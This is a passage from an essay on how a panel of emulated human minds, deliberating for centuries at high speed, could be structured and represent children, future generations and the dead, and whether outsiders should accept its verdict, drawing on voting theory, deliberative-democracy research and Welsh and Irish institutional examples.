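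By year 300, the engineer's 30 copies have lived a total of 9,000 years, and each might reasonably feel entitled to a full vote. That claim would be strong in a society of emulations voting on their own affairs. It is much weaker on a panel whose votes are supposed to represent people outside it, because running more copies of the engineer doesn't increase the number of living people who resemble the engineer.

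The last rule resembles Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion, and a participant in *Ideas wanted* also proposed it. Dividing one vote among the copies keeps the total constant, so copying alone can't change the balance. Unlike one vote per template, this rule also records how the engineer's copies split, and it keeps the panel's effective number at about 100 however closely the copies' views are correlated. This makes it the best of the four rules for a panel, although each of the 30 copies gets only a thirtieth of a vote because they share an origin.

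Another proposal was to give copies full votes once they had diverged. Others replied that people could design emulations not to diverge, and that a required percentage of difference would be easy to fake. Dr Evil's unique experiences would be one way to fake it. It is also unclear how much honest copies would diverge. Oesterheld expects especially strong correlations between copies that shared all their experiences until recently, while Hanson suggested in a 1994 article that someone with a million copies would try hard to be different from them. Neither had evidence about copies that have spent 300 years apart.

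Dividing a vote among copies also requires a rule for what happens to a deleted copy's share. If the share passed to the other copies, the 18 supporters would gain by deleting the 12 opponents, because the engineer's full vote would then go to the plan. If the share disappeared, the operators could cancel votes by deleting copies. The project should therefore forbid deletion except at a copy's own request, and perhaps let that copy choose who inherits its share.

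### Choosing which copy to keep

None of these rules would stop a project from making many copies of a person and seating only the one it liked. Suppose the operators want the farmer to support artificial minds, and each run of her emulation has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If they secretly run her 30 times, the chance that at least one copy supports artificial minds is about 96 per cent, and they can then seat that copy. The panel would still have 100 templates with one vote each, so the public would see nothing wrong.

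Copies also allow people to practise manipulation. Hanson imagined investors repeating experiments on uploads from identical starting points to change their values. He didn't recommend this, but thought someone would try it if it worked. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses, which an attacker could then exploit in every other copy. A lobbyist who stole the farmer's saved file could try 1,000 versions of an argument on her and use the most persuasive one on the panellist. To guard against this, the project should keep saved versions as secure as ballots, announce in advance how many times it will run each person, and publish every result.

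Copies can also influence the panel without voting. Thirty copies of the engineer can join 30 conversations at once. If every emulation gave equal weight to all 129 opinions, the copies would have 23 per cent of the influence on the consensus, with only 1 per cent of the votes. Making copies share speaking time would reduce this advantage, but that rule would be much harder to enforce than a limit on votes.

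### Similar candidates and similar voters

The independence of clones criterion in voting theory, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, concerns similar candidates, so it doesn't solve the problem of copied voters. A set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks another candidate between them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone can't change whether the winner comes from that set, or which candidate outside it wins.

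Suppose 55 panellists want to fill the stars with artificial minds and 45 want to leave the stars alone. In a vote between the two, the first option wins. Now suppose someone splits that option into a fast plan and a slow one, and its supporters divide 28 to 27. If each panellist votes for a single option, leaving the stars alone wins with 45 votes.

Under other rules, adding a clone helps the original option instead. With three options, the Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose opponents of the plan add a slightly worse version of their own option, which everyone ranks just below the original. The plan gets 110 points from its 55 supporters. Leaving the stars alone gets 90 points from its 45 supporters and 55 from the other side, so it wins with 145. Ranked pairs, a method that Tideman proposed and later refined with Thomas Zavist,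 avoids both problems. It compares the options two at a time and accepts the results in order, starting with the largest majority and skipping any that contradict those already accepted.

The panel should use such a rule when it chooses among several proposals, because a faction with 1,000 years to plan would have time to invent near-duplicate proposals. But ranked pairs, like any ordinary rule that ignores who cast each vote, would still count 30 identical ballots from the engineer's copies as 30 ballots. To limit copied voters, the project needs a reliable record of which template each voter came from.

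Copies could also be candidates, for example if the panel elected someone to present its verdict to the public and all 30 engineers stood. On the first day, the other panellists would have no reason to rank anyone else between them, so the engineers would be clones in Tideman's sense. By year 300, a panellist might rank one engineer first, the farmer second and another engineer last, and those two engineers would no longer count as clones under the criterion.

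## Speaking for children, future generations and the dead

Every template on the panel is an adult who was alive to volunteer. About 30 per cent of living people are under 18, and some adults can't understand what a scan is. Roughly 109 billion people have died, and nobody knows how many will be born. The argument for the panel requires someone on it to speak for the people the project can't scan, so the project first has to decide which of them have a claim to be represented.

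### Who has a claim to be represented

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin examined this principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began with the problem that a group can't vote on who its members are, because it would already have to know who could vote. Including only the people a law binds also seems too narrow, since a national fishing quota binds only domestic fishermen but affects the catch of foreign ones too.

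Goodin argued that including only the people a decision actually affects is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. If the panel decides to fill other star systems with artificial minds, its decision will affect those minds, but if it refuses, they will never exist. Under this rule, the project would have to know what the panel will decide before choosing its members.

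Goodin's alternative is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But someone has to choose which options to consider, and almost anything could be an option. He concluded that the principle ideally means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that can't be done, he suggested international law under which outsiders could claim compensation. This wouldn't help here, because nobody can compensate people who have died or were never born.

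*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. The panel already claims to speak for everyone, so the harder question for the project is how much each person should count. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss giving people more votes the more a decision affects them. Future people might then outvote everyone alive. If the plan for the stars would create 100 trillion minds, and seats were allocated in proportion to numbers, the eight billion people alive today would get less than a hundredth of one seat. Anyone could win by proposing to create enough supporters, even if none of those supporters existed yet.

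Yudkowsky avoided this in 2004 by starting from "humanity's billions as they exist today", whose considered wishes could then extend membership to others, such as chimpanzees. His later Arbital page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, defends this starting point. People can give animals a say if they decide on reflection that animals deserve one, but including animals from the start might make a mistake permanent if people would have decided otherwise. The page treats the dead in the same way, adding that they can't complain about being left out. It does include young children and uncontacted tribes, since they will live in the future that the decision shapes and ignoring them seems worse than ignoring the dead.

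Part of this defence concerns who could make trouble for the project, not who has a claim. Artificial minds that don't exist yet can't protest either, and Arbital considers the possibility that 90 per cent of people would, even on reflection, accept a world where they could own such minds as slaves. A commenter on the page lists rival starting points, including everyone who has ever lived and the people of future generations, and argues that none is obvious enough to end the dispute.

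Starting with living people is still the most workable rule, because they are the only group whose members anyone could list. But the rule relies on the panel being able to admit others later, so the panel should settle who else counts before it approves anything irreversible.

### Children

Parents can agree to risky surgery for a child because it might help the child. No parent could reasonably agree to a scan that would kill a healthy child for the panel's benefit. A dying child is a harder case. In 2016 the High Court in London considered a 14-year-old with terminal cancer who wanted to be cryopreserved. Her parents disagreed with each other, and the judge gave her mother the sole right to decide what happened to her body, which went to a facility in the United States. But the girl had asked for a chance to live longer. A child could hardly understand what it would mean to agree to spend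 centuries debating with adults.

She also wouldn't stay a child. At a thousand times human speed, an eight-year-old emulation would turn 18 in less than four days. The panel would have a child's point of view for 1 per cent of its deliberation, and after that an adult who had grown up among 99 older colleagues and learned most of what she believed from them. The operators could keep restarting her from the original scan, but then she would never grow up, and it is hard to think of a reason that would justify doing this to anyone.

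If children can't sit on the panel, their parents might vote for them. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed this for national elections in 1986, and people now call it Demeny voting. Suppose 60 of the 100 panellists are parents. Giving children weight in proportion to their numbers would take about 43 extra votes. Parents would then hold 72 per cent of all votes, but the effective number of deliberators would fall only to about 94. If just 25 panellists were parents, as among the cryonicists in Marty's survey, each parent would have 2.7 votes and the effective number would be about 79.

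Religious people tend to have more children, so if votes depended on family size, Demeny voting would also give more weight to a group that is probably reluctant to volunteer. But parents wouldn't have to use the extra votes as their children would want, and the panel's speed makes this worse. If the farmer had left an eight-year-old daughter in Bihar, the girl would be nine when the panel finished, while her mother would have spent 1,000 years without her.

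Young adults could speak for children from memory. An 18-year-old remembers being told what to do all day, and may notice things that parents have stopped questioning. Yudkowsky lists sending children to school, without claiming that it is wrong, among the ordinary practices that later generations might consider a crime. A panel of people over 40 might never raise the question. Young adults could say less about early childhood, because most people remember almost nothing from before the age of three.

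How much a child's present wishes should count is also unclear. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who decides to celebrate his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. Hardly anyone thinks his family should plan for it. For decisions about the distant future, what children will want as adults probably matters more than what they want now, and 18-year-olds are closer to wanting those things than anyone else the project could scan. The simplest arrangement would be a quota for people under 25, with no extra votes for parents.

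### People with severe cognitive disabilities

A test that required candidates to follow an argument would exclude people with severe cognitive disabilities, even if the pass mark were low. About 1 per cent of people have an intellectual disability, so they would hold one seat on a proportional panel of 100. Most of them have a mild disability and can speak for themselves with some help, but they may have little idea what life is like for someone who has never used language.

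Yudkowsky saw a related problem with infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. If a machine worked out what each of them would want using only what was in that person's mind, it might not find a wish to become or remain what others consider a full human being. He thought it would be wrong to divert infants from growing up just because a six-month-old's mind contains no desire to do so. He preferred that the decision follow the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, though he admitted that later generations might blame him for this.

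That seems right for infants, who will grow up if nobody interferes. It is less clearly right for a disabled adult, because the majority would be deciding whether he needs rescuing from the way he lives. A project might scan such a person and adjust the emulation until it could join the debate. But the resulting panellist would no longer live as he does, and could differ from him as much as the farmer differs from her village in year 200.

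The views that people with dementia once held about how they should live can conflict with what they seem to want now. In 1993 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the earlier views should prevail. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should consider the person as she is now, who may be enjoying a life that her younger self would have despised. Someone in the early stages could still agree to be scanned for emulation. But if the emulation didn't develop the disease, it would represent people who fear dementia rather than people who have it.

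The best proxy for severely disabled people is probably a long-term carer. A sister who knows which sounds frighten her brother can tell the panel a good deal about his interests, even though she can't say what, if anything, he thinks about other star systems.

### Future people depend on the verdict

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the non-identity problem famous in 1984. If a couple conceive a month later, they have a different child, because a different sperm and egg meet. Any large policy affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two or three centuries, probably nobody alive would have existed under a different policy.

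Suppose the panel must choose between using up resources quickly and using them slowly. If it chooses the fast option, people in 2300 will have hard lives that are still worth living. If it chooses the slow option, different people will exist in 2300, and they will have better lives. The fast option seems worse, but it doesn't make anyone in 2300 worse off, because the people living then would not otherwise have existed. Their proxy therefore can't object that it harms them.

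In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, and he welcomes this conclusion because it means democracy has no duty to include them. But the proxy could speak for whoever lives in 2300, just as a town council can plan for future residents without knowing who they will be. This works well when each option leads to about the same number of people with similar needs, but badly for the plan to fill the stars, where one option produces trillions of minds and the other produces none. Philosophers disagree about whether the chance to create good lives is itself a reason to create them, and a proxy who spoke for those trillions would already be taking a side in that dispute.

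The verdict would also shape what future people value. Children in 2500 may learn at school that the plan was humanity's greatest achievement if the panel approves it, or that humanity wisely left the stars alone if the panel rejects it. Either way, most of them will probably be glad of the decision. Yudkowsky faced this circularity in 2004. He wanted his AI to look ahead and check which parts of the future people would value, but its own output would be one of the main forces shaping that future. He wrote that he was still working out how to avoid an infinite loop.

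Future people's regret would be better evidence than their approval, because the panel's own decision could have produced the approval. Regret is hard to forecast centuries ahead, but if a choice seems likely to horrify even people raised to admire it, the panel has a strong reason not to make it.

### Asking people to speak from the future

Future Design, a research programme in Japan, has tested what happens when living people speak for future generations. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 180 students in 60 groups of three, arranged in 12 chains of five groups. The groups in each chain played in turn, and each had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money to share. For the first group, option A paid 3,600 yen (about $35 at the time) and option B paid 2,700. Choosing A cut both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while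 choosing B left them unchanged. If every group chose A, the payment would fall from 3,600 yen to nothing by the fifth group.

In seven of the chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This proxy still received a share of the present group's money. The instructions did not use the word "generation".

| | No proxy | One proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Groups choosing the sustainable option, B | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
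| Ordinary members favouring B by the end | 28% | 54% |
| Proxies favouring B by the end | – | 70% |

Ordinary members also moved towards B, so the proxies did more than add their own votes. They made the most difference in groups where at least one member had scored as less concerned about others on a questionnaire. None of the nine such groups without a proxy chose B, compared with 13 of the 21 that had one. Where all three members were concerned about others, the proxy made no clear difference.

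Groups could see what earlier groups in their chain had chosen, so the 60 decisions weren't independent, and the statistical test probably overstates how certain the result is. Comparing whole chains shows the same pattern. Every chain with proxies chose B at least twice, while three of the five without them chose it once or never. Kamijo and colleagues point out that students in Japan may have done what they thought their professors wanted, and that participants could see their successors in the waiting room.

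A more serious limitation for the panel is that everyone knew the later groups wanted more money. The experiment therefore tested whether a proxy could get others to care about a known interest, but not whether a proxy could discover an unknown one.

The idea has since spread beyond the laboratory. Saijo (2019), in *Future Design*, says that the idea was first used in practice in the Japanese township of Yahaba. He was also surprised to learn that the Iroquois in North America had long considered such issues from the viewpoint of the seventh generation to come. Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Consumers’ values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production*, had consumers consider rice policy from the perspective of people living in 2050. Someone asked to imagine 2050 can at least assume that people will still eat and grow old, whereas the panel's proxies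 would have to imagine beings who might do neither.

### What a commissioner can do

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* created a commissioner to speak for people not yet born and guard "the ability of future generations to meet their needs". This wording means that she has to guess what future people will need to pursue their goals, but not what those goals will be.

She can give advice, do research, require public bodies to hand over information, and review how well they consider the long term. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a review's recommendations, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course. If it doesn't follow them, it must publish its reasons and say what, if anything, it will do instead.

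The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales cannot punish public bodies or overturn decisions they have already taken. She also cannot use her reviews to examine such decisions individually, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Senedd Research's *Back to the Future Generations Commissioner* describes reviews as her strongest power, and reports that the first commissioner had launched only two by the last year of her seven-year term. One covered purchasing by nine public bodies, and the other covered the workings of the Welsh Government, whose ministers appoint the commissioner.

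An office with stronger powers to represent future generations might not survive. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could in effect delay bills by asking for time to examine them, but it let the post lapse in 2006. The unborn can't vote against politicians who abolish their representative, so she depends on the goodwill of those same politicians, whom she is supposed to restrain.

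If the emulated panel adopted the Welsh rule, its other members would have to answer a proxy's objections in writing. This would be useful because people in 2500 could at least read why the panel had overruled their proxy.

### Whether the dead have interests

If the project gave equal weight to everyone who has ever lived, the dead would get about 93 of the 100 seats. *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle* (2020) argues that the all-affected principle requires including them, because others can harm them or change their legal position. This argument depends on whether anyone can harm a person who no longer exists.

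*Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025) reviews the debate over whether people can be harmed after they die. The main argument that they can, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg made in 1974, begins with harms that people never notice. Suppose a man's friends betray him and mock him behind his back, but he never finds out and his life feels just as pleasant as before. Many people think his life has still gone badly. If something can be bad for him without affecting his experience, the fact that the dead experience nothing doesn't mean they can't be harmed.

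Critics such as Ernest Partridge and Joan Callahan reply that the betrayed man exists, whereas after death there is nobody to harm. In 1984 George Pitcher argued that the victim is the person as they were when alive. Suppose a man wants to be cremated and his family buries him. The burial makes it true that he spent his last years with a wish that would never be fulfilled. It does this without causing anything in the past, just as a woman who says today's cigarette is her last makes that statement false if she smokes another in five years.

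James Stacey Taylor, another sceptic, thinks defenders still have to show that harm can work this way. Heathwood believes they can. But the defence relies on frustrated wishes being bad for people, and Brandt's roller coaster is a problem for that too. The boy no longer has his wish at 50, and nobody thinks he is harmed if he stays off the ride. The dead no longer have their wishes either. Defenders can reply that the boy wanted to ride at 50 only if he still wanted to then, whereas nobody makes their funeral wishes conditional on still having them after death.

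Even if posthumous harm is possible, it may have little bearing on the panel's work. Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger on a journey and hoping that she recovers. If she recovers and he never hears of it, her recovery hasn't made his own life go better. Wishes seem to affect a person's welfare only when they concern that person's life or something they worked for. A medieval farmer's wish for her grave to remain undisturbed would qualify, but her opinion about what should fill the universe probably wouldn't, unless she had devoted her life to it.

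### A hearing instead of a seat

People can have duties to the dead even if the dead cannot be harmed. Partridge denies that we can harm the dead but accepts that we can wrong them, for instance by breaking a promise to them. The panel could therefore have a duty to respect burial places and promises to the dead, and it could fulfil that duty without giving anyone a vote on their behalf.

Giving seats to the dead would also lock in opinions they might later have changed. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000. He suggests that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between Black and white people, and that some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led there. Many would presumably have changed their minds if they had lived through the two centuries in between, but the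 surviving records show only what they thought while they were alive.

Ideas differ from votes because an argument can be worth hearing even when nobody alive holds it. Many beliefs of the dead still have living followers, and a fair lottery would seat some of those followers. Other beliefs, such as the religions of peoples who left no descendants, have no followers left. A few historians among the panel's advisers could present these views in their strongest form, but they would mostly be the views of people who could write or whom someone wrote about.

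Preserved brains are the only remains of legally dead people that a project could conceivably scan. These people may not be dead in every sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "threshold death" for the point at which nothing can prevent a person's extinction. If a preserved brain holds enough detail to emulate its owner, and the emulation would be that person, the owner may not have reached this point. Arbital counts cryonics patients, if someone could revive them, along with young children.

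Cryonics patients would be very poor representatives of the dead. Only about one in every 270 million people who have died was preserved, and the first of them died in 1967, so none can speak for people from earlier centuries. A project that scanned them should count them among its volunteers from modern rich countries.

### What a proxy can and cannot do

A proxy can report people's interests, imagine their point of view or hold a veto for them.

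Reporting interests works best for children and disabled people, because carers can see what hurts them. For future people, it works only for basic needs. But nearly everyone on the panel will already agree that people need food, safety and freedom from pain, and a proxy who reports only these needs can add little on whether artificial minds should exist.

The Japanese experiment suggests that imagining a point of view can change a discussion, but a vivid and mistaken proxy might change it just as much. When proxies speak for living adults, researchers can measure their accuracy. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies that asked patients what treatment they would want in various situations, and asked their relatives or chosen proxies to predict the answers. The proxies were right 68 per cent of the time, even though most had known the patient for years and the questions were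 about familiar things such as whether to accept a ventilator.

Weaker checks exist for children and the dead. Researchers could ask young adults whether their parents had understood them at 12. They could hide some of a dead woman's letters from a historian and ask him to predict what was in them. But they have nothing to compare a prediction about the unborn with. Waiting until those people exist doesn't solve the problem, since by then the verdict will have influenced what they think, and the people who would have lived under the rejected option will never exist. In 2050 someone could compare the Japanese consumers' guesses with real opinions about rice. But success over 25 years would be little evidence that such predictions work over 2,500 years, or for minds that aren't human.

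A proxy with a veto needs less imagination, because she only has to recognise a disaster. Yudkowsky similarly suggested that his AI should heed warnings from people's distant future selves more readily than their positive instructions. But each extra veto can block more good proposals, as a second chamber would. If three proxies each wrongly rejected a fifth of good proposals, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block about half. A veto also favours some possible future people over others. If the proxy blocks the plan for the stars, the minds it would have created will never exist, even though she was supposed to speak for them too.

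A power to delay would suit the panel better than a permanent veto. The proxy for future people could stop any irreversible proposal for 50 subjective years while the others answered her objections and looked for a version that kept more options open. If the panel ran at a thousand times human speed, the delay would last about 18 days in the outside world.

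## Whether those outside the panel should accept its verdict

Suppose the panel reports after one calendar year that 80 of its 100 members want to fill other star systems with artificial minds. Whether people would accept this verdict is a separate question from whether they would have good reason to. They might accept a bad verdict because they like the panellists, or reject a good one because they distrust the company that ran the computers.

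### What makes outsiders accept an assembly's advice

Nobody has tested how the public would react to an emulated panel. The closest evidence is about mini-publics, which are citizens' assemblies and similar groups chosen by lot.

In a preregistered experiment in late 2022, 1,308 adults in Ireland said whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week, then read an invented account of how the country had decided the matter. In one version, parliament decided alone. In the others, a mini-public advised it first. The mini-public either mirrored the population or overrepresented one group by 5 or 20 percentage points. That group was either university graduates or people who disagreed with the respondent about basic income. The mini-public's advice and parliament's decision always went against the respondent's wishes, because people who get the outcome they want seldom object to how it was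 reached.

A mini-public that mirrored the population raised ratings of fairness and willingness to accept the decision by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with parliament deciding alone. Overrepresenting people from the other side by five percentage points cut that gain roughly in half, and overrepresenting them by 20 points eliminated it. Overrepresenting graduates by five points also halved the gain in fairness and cut the gain in acceptance by more than half.

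On an evenly split question, more than a third of random panels of 100 would have a bias of at least five points by chance. Quotas for opinions about artificial minds could prevent this at the start, but in the example, support on the panel then rises from 45 to 80 while public opinion doesn't change. The experiment didn't test whether outsiders would regard such a gap as bias or as the result of learning. Participants were also told the exact size of the bias, which the public rarely knows about a real assembly, and parliament always kept the final say.

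A study in Luxembourg used a real assembly, which the government set up in 2022 to advise on climate policy. Researchers told most of their 2,250 survey respondents one true fact each about its members, for example that 40 per cent had a master's degree, compared with 30 per cent of the population. They told a control group nothing about the members. Everyone then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to accept the recommendations of such an assembly. None of the six facts changed the average significantly. The control group averaged 6.2, and the highest average was 6.3, among people who learned that Luxembourg nationals' share of seats matched their share of the population.

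Some groups did react. Among people who had been doubtful or undecided about assemblies in an earlier survey, learning about that fair share raised the average from 5.9 to 6.4. People who had been favourable became less willing to accept the results when they learned that the assembly had too few members with little schooling, or too many supporters of the government or of climate action. Highly educated respondents who heard about the shortage of less educated members scored almost a point below the control group, so they weren't just looking for people like themselves. But the researchers divided the sample in several ways, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

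The two studies may differ because the Luxembourg assembly hadn't yet written its recommendations, so respondents there had nothing to dislike, while the Irish respondents had all just lost. If a panel's make-up matters most to the losers, it would matter a great deal to the billions of people who oppose filling space with artificial minds.

### The charge of blind deference

Lafont points out that surveys of what people accept can't show what they ought to accept. She argues that deliberation makes a panel resemble the public less, and she also objects that following the verdict of a panel you didn't join is "blind deference". By this she means deferring to someone without any reason to expect their decision to match the one you would make if you were informed and had thought about it. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin.

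A man who knows nothing about pensions isn't deferring blindly in this sense if he follows a representative who shares his aims. But the farmer's neighbours in Bihar would be if they followed the panel only because they thought it wise, since its verdict could still go against everything they value. Their deference would be blind even if they chose it freely. Lafont compares people who do so to citizens who authorise a dictator and call the result a democracy because they could later change their minds.

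She also argues that nobody can adopt a verdict as their own without knowing the reasons for it. A neighbour who hears only that the panel approved the plan for the stars can't tell whether it did so because artificial minds would be happy, because any thinking being is better than empty space, or because someone worse would otherwise get there first. These reasons have different implications for how he should think about animals, having children or war, so he can obey the verdict but doesn't know which of his other beliefs to revise.

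### Replies to the charge

Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, replies that following a panel need not be blind if its members had clear reasons for changing their minds. Someone who did not take part in the Japanese pension poll can easily understand the worry about investment risk and decide whether to share it.

The number of panellists who changed their minds can also help outsiders estimate which side of a divided panel they would have taken, so Lafont's claim that they can't tell seems too strong. If all 45 original supporters of the plan still support it, then 35 of the 55 original opponents have changed their minds. Assuming that deliberation affected the panel as it would have affected everyone, an opponent outside the panel could estimate a 64 per cent chance that she would have changed her mind too. The project could publish the same figure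 for opponents who are parents or who pray every day. By Lafont's own definition, deference isn't blind if there is even a weak reason to expect agreement. But these groups soon become tiny, and the farmer's neighbours would have a sample of one. A single panel also can't show that deliberation would have affected everyone else in the same way.

Another reply is that people already accept the verdicts of juries they didn't sit on. Leib, Serota and Ponet, in *Fiduciary Principles and the Jury*, compare jurors to doctors and lawyers, who have power over other people's interests and therefore owe them loyalty and care. They argue that jurors also have a duty to take a real part in the deliberation. Panellists could have the same duties, but jurors work under a judge, and a convicted defendant can usually appeal. Jurors also live under the same laws as everyone else.

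Juries mostly decide questions of fact, whereas the panel would decide questions of value. Nwanevu (2026) makes this objection in *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's latest book, *Politics Without Politicians*. He argues that finding a man guilty of murder is a different kind of task from deciding whether a country should have the death penalty. Landemore (2025) notes in *From citizen-consumers to citizen-legislators* that juries sometimes judge the law itself, as when they acquit someone they believe is guilty. But she accepts that a democracy modelled on juries may underplay conflicts between worldviews with no common measure, and that critics may worry about the lack of elections to hold members to account.

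A panel could also inform a decision that other people make. Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, suggest that mini-publics can give some citizens trustworthy signals, and they call relying on these signals "semi-blind deference". As Lafont describes their proposal, people can rely on a recommendation that agrees with what they already think, but should look into the reasons if it challenges their views or if the panel was almost evenly split. Lafont agrees, but doesn't think this is blind at all. She worries about people who support a proposal only because the panel's majority did. If they raised the proposal's share of the vote from 65 to 80 per cent, its opponents would appear to face far more conviction than existed.

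Landemore wants assemblies chosen by lot to replace elected legislatures, but she doesn't want them to do all the deliberating for everyone else. In an interview with Chwalisz, in *Politics Without Politicians*, she says people should experiment with AI agents that take over parts of deliberation, but that if they handed over all of it, they would lose the ability to understand decisions and make them their own, and would defer blindly to an AI. Although she was talking about agents trained on people's preferences, and an emulated panellist would be a person, the people outside the panel would be just as out of practice at deliberating.

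### Explaining a thousand years in one

Ballange (2024) argues that outsiders can reasonably trust a mini-public if its process is transparent and it can justify its recommendations. The emulated panel could nominally meet the first condition by publishing everything its members said. But if they held just one conversation for four hours a day, the transcript would run to about 13 billion words, and reading it for eight hours a day would take about 300 years. AI systems could summarise it, but the public would then have to trust the summaries as well as the panel. Each faction on the panel should therefore write its own account, and the minority should have as much space as the majority.

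Staged reports would let people follow the argument in smaller steps. A report every 50 subjective years would make 20 reports, but they would appear 18 days apart, far too quickly for a public debate. In Ireland, 13 months passed between an assembly's votes on abortion and the referendum. The project could pause the emulations for three months after each report, and they wouldn't notice the wait. The whole process would then take about six years instead of one. Outsiders' early objections could also reach the panel before it had built centuries of argument on a mistake. But the panel would become less independent, since organised campaigns would try to influence it during every pause.

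Some reasons may be impossible to turn into an argument that outsiders can check. Suppose the farmer stopped caring whether people are born because she has lived as software for 200 years and found it a good life. Her neighbours would have to trust her testimony, and she has an interest in believing that her own life is worthwhile.

Fishkin's more ambitious remedy is Deliberation Day, which he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004. Everyone would get a paid holiday to discuss public issues and question competing experts in local gatherings of about 500 people, divided into groups of around a dozen. Fishkin now thinks online meetings with automated moderators could make this affordable. If nearly everyone took part, hardly anyone would have to accept the result of a discussion they had missed. In a day spent on the panel's reports, people could test the main reasons and find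 out which ones they couldn't accept, though they couldn't reproduce 1,000 years of thought.

Lafont thinks people who lose a case in a constitutional court still gain something valuable, because the court's published reasons help them reopen the question later. Opponents of an irreversible plan would also get the panel's reasons, but they couldn't undo the plan once it was carried out, so they have to be able to challenge the verdict before anyone acts on it.

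### Consent in advance

If the world voted on the panel before the first scan, a majority could authorise it in Pitkin's formal sense. But that majority would be agreeing to obey the verdict whatever it was, and Lafont calls such deference blind. Voters couldn't even know the possible verdicts, since the panel might invent options nobody had thought of. If 60 per cent voted yes, more than three billion people would be on the side that refused, counting children in the same proportion. Consent in advance is more useful for a smaller commitment, such as funding the panel and giving it a hearing.

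### Ratification by referendum

A referendum on the verdict would let outsiders make the final decision. Reviewers disagree about how much power Landemore's book gives referendums. democracy.community's *A Book of Democratic Briliance and Deliberative Myopia* reports that her lottery-based legislature would have to send its proposals to the whole population for ratification, while Nwanevu finds the authority of her referendums ambiguous.

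Past referendums show that voters don't always approve what an assembly recommends, though some apparent rejections are less clear than they look.

| Referendum | Assembly's proposal | Text put to voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | A new voting system, BC-STV | The same system, by name | Over 57% yes, but 60% needed |
| Ireland, 2018 | Replace the constitutional restriction on abortion with a power for parliament to legislate | Very close | 66% yes |
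| Ireland, 2024 (family) | Protect families not based on marriage | Similar aim, but with the phrase "durable relationships" | 68% no |
| Ireland, 2024 (care) | Oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and wider community | The state would "strive" to support care within families | 74% no |

British Columbia is the clearest test, because the ballot question included the words "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform". According to ParticipateDB's *British Columbia Citizens Assembly on Electoral Reform*, the assembly's 160 members had met roughly every other weekend for a year. A majority of voters supported their proposal, but according to Participedia it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60 per cent. The province voted on the same system again in 2009, and support fell to 39 per cent.

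In 2018 Irish voters approved a change that the assembly had supported. In the assembly, 87 per cent of members had voted against keeping the existing restriction in full, and 57 per cent had preferred the kind of replacement that later appeared on the ballot. In 2024 the government's wording differed from the assembly's, especially on care, where it weakened the state's duty and left out the wider community. Some people who voted no wanted a stronger duty, so the result doesn't show that the public rejected the assembly's proposal. Voters disagreed more clearly with a deliberative panel in 2015, when 73 per cent refused to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates, a change that a convention of citizens and politicians had narrowly supported.

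Assemblies can also misjudge the public. Members of France's climate convention chose not to send their proposals to a referendum. Landemore says they feared that outsiders would vote against them. Polls found majority support for 13 of the 14 main proposals. The exception, a lower speed limit on motorways, was also the least popular inside the convention. If people who went home between sessions could misjudge the public this badly, panellists who had been away for centuries shouldn't decide whether a vote is necessary.

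The main objection to ratification by referendum is that it gives the final decision to people who haven't done the reflecting. If the panel discovered a moral error as widespread as the acceptance of slavery once was, most voters might still be making it. A referendum is therefore better suited to stopping irreversible plans than to deciding whether the panel is right.

### Vetoes and advice

A worldwide majority could still override whole religions or regions. Giving each of them a veto would prevent this, but it could also block most good plans. If 20 groups decided independently and each had a 90 per cent chance of approving a good plan, only 12 per cent of good plans would pass. A veto that protects one minority can also hurt another. In 2015 the Northern Ireland Assembly voted 53 to 51 for same-sex marriage, but unionists blocked it with a procedure meant to protect the region's two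 main communities.

British Columbia used a milder rule, which required 60 per cent of all votes and a majority in 60 per cent of electoral districts. A world referendum could similarly require majorities in most regions. If the panel proposed dividing something, such as the reachable star systems, dissenting groups could keep a share for their own purposes instead of blocking the whole plan. Keeping a share wouldn't satisfy people who think nobody should create artificial minds anywhere.

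The panel could be limited to a veto. Landemore describes a proposal by John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright in which a permanent citizens' assembly could block an elected chamber. An emulated panel with that power could stop a government or company from settling the stars, but not order anyone to settle them. Outsiders would have to accept only its refusals, though a permanent refusal would also decide the matter.

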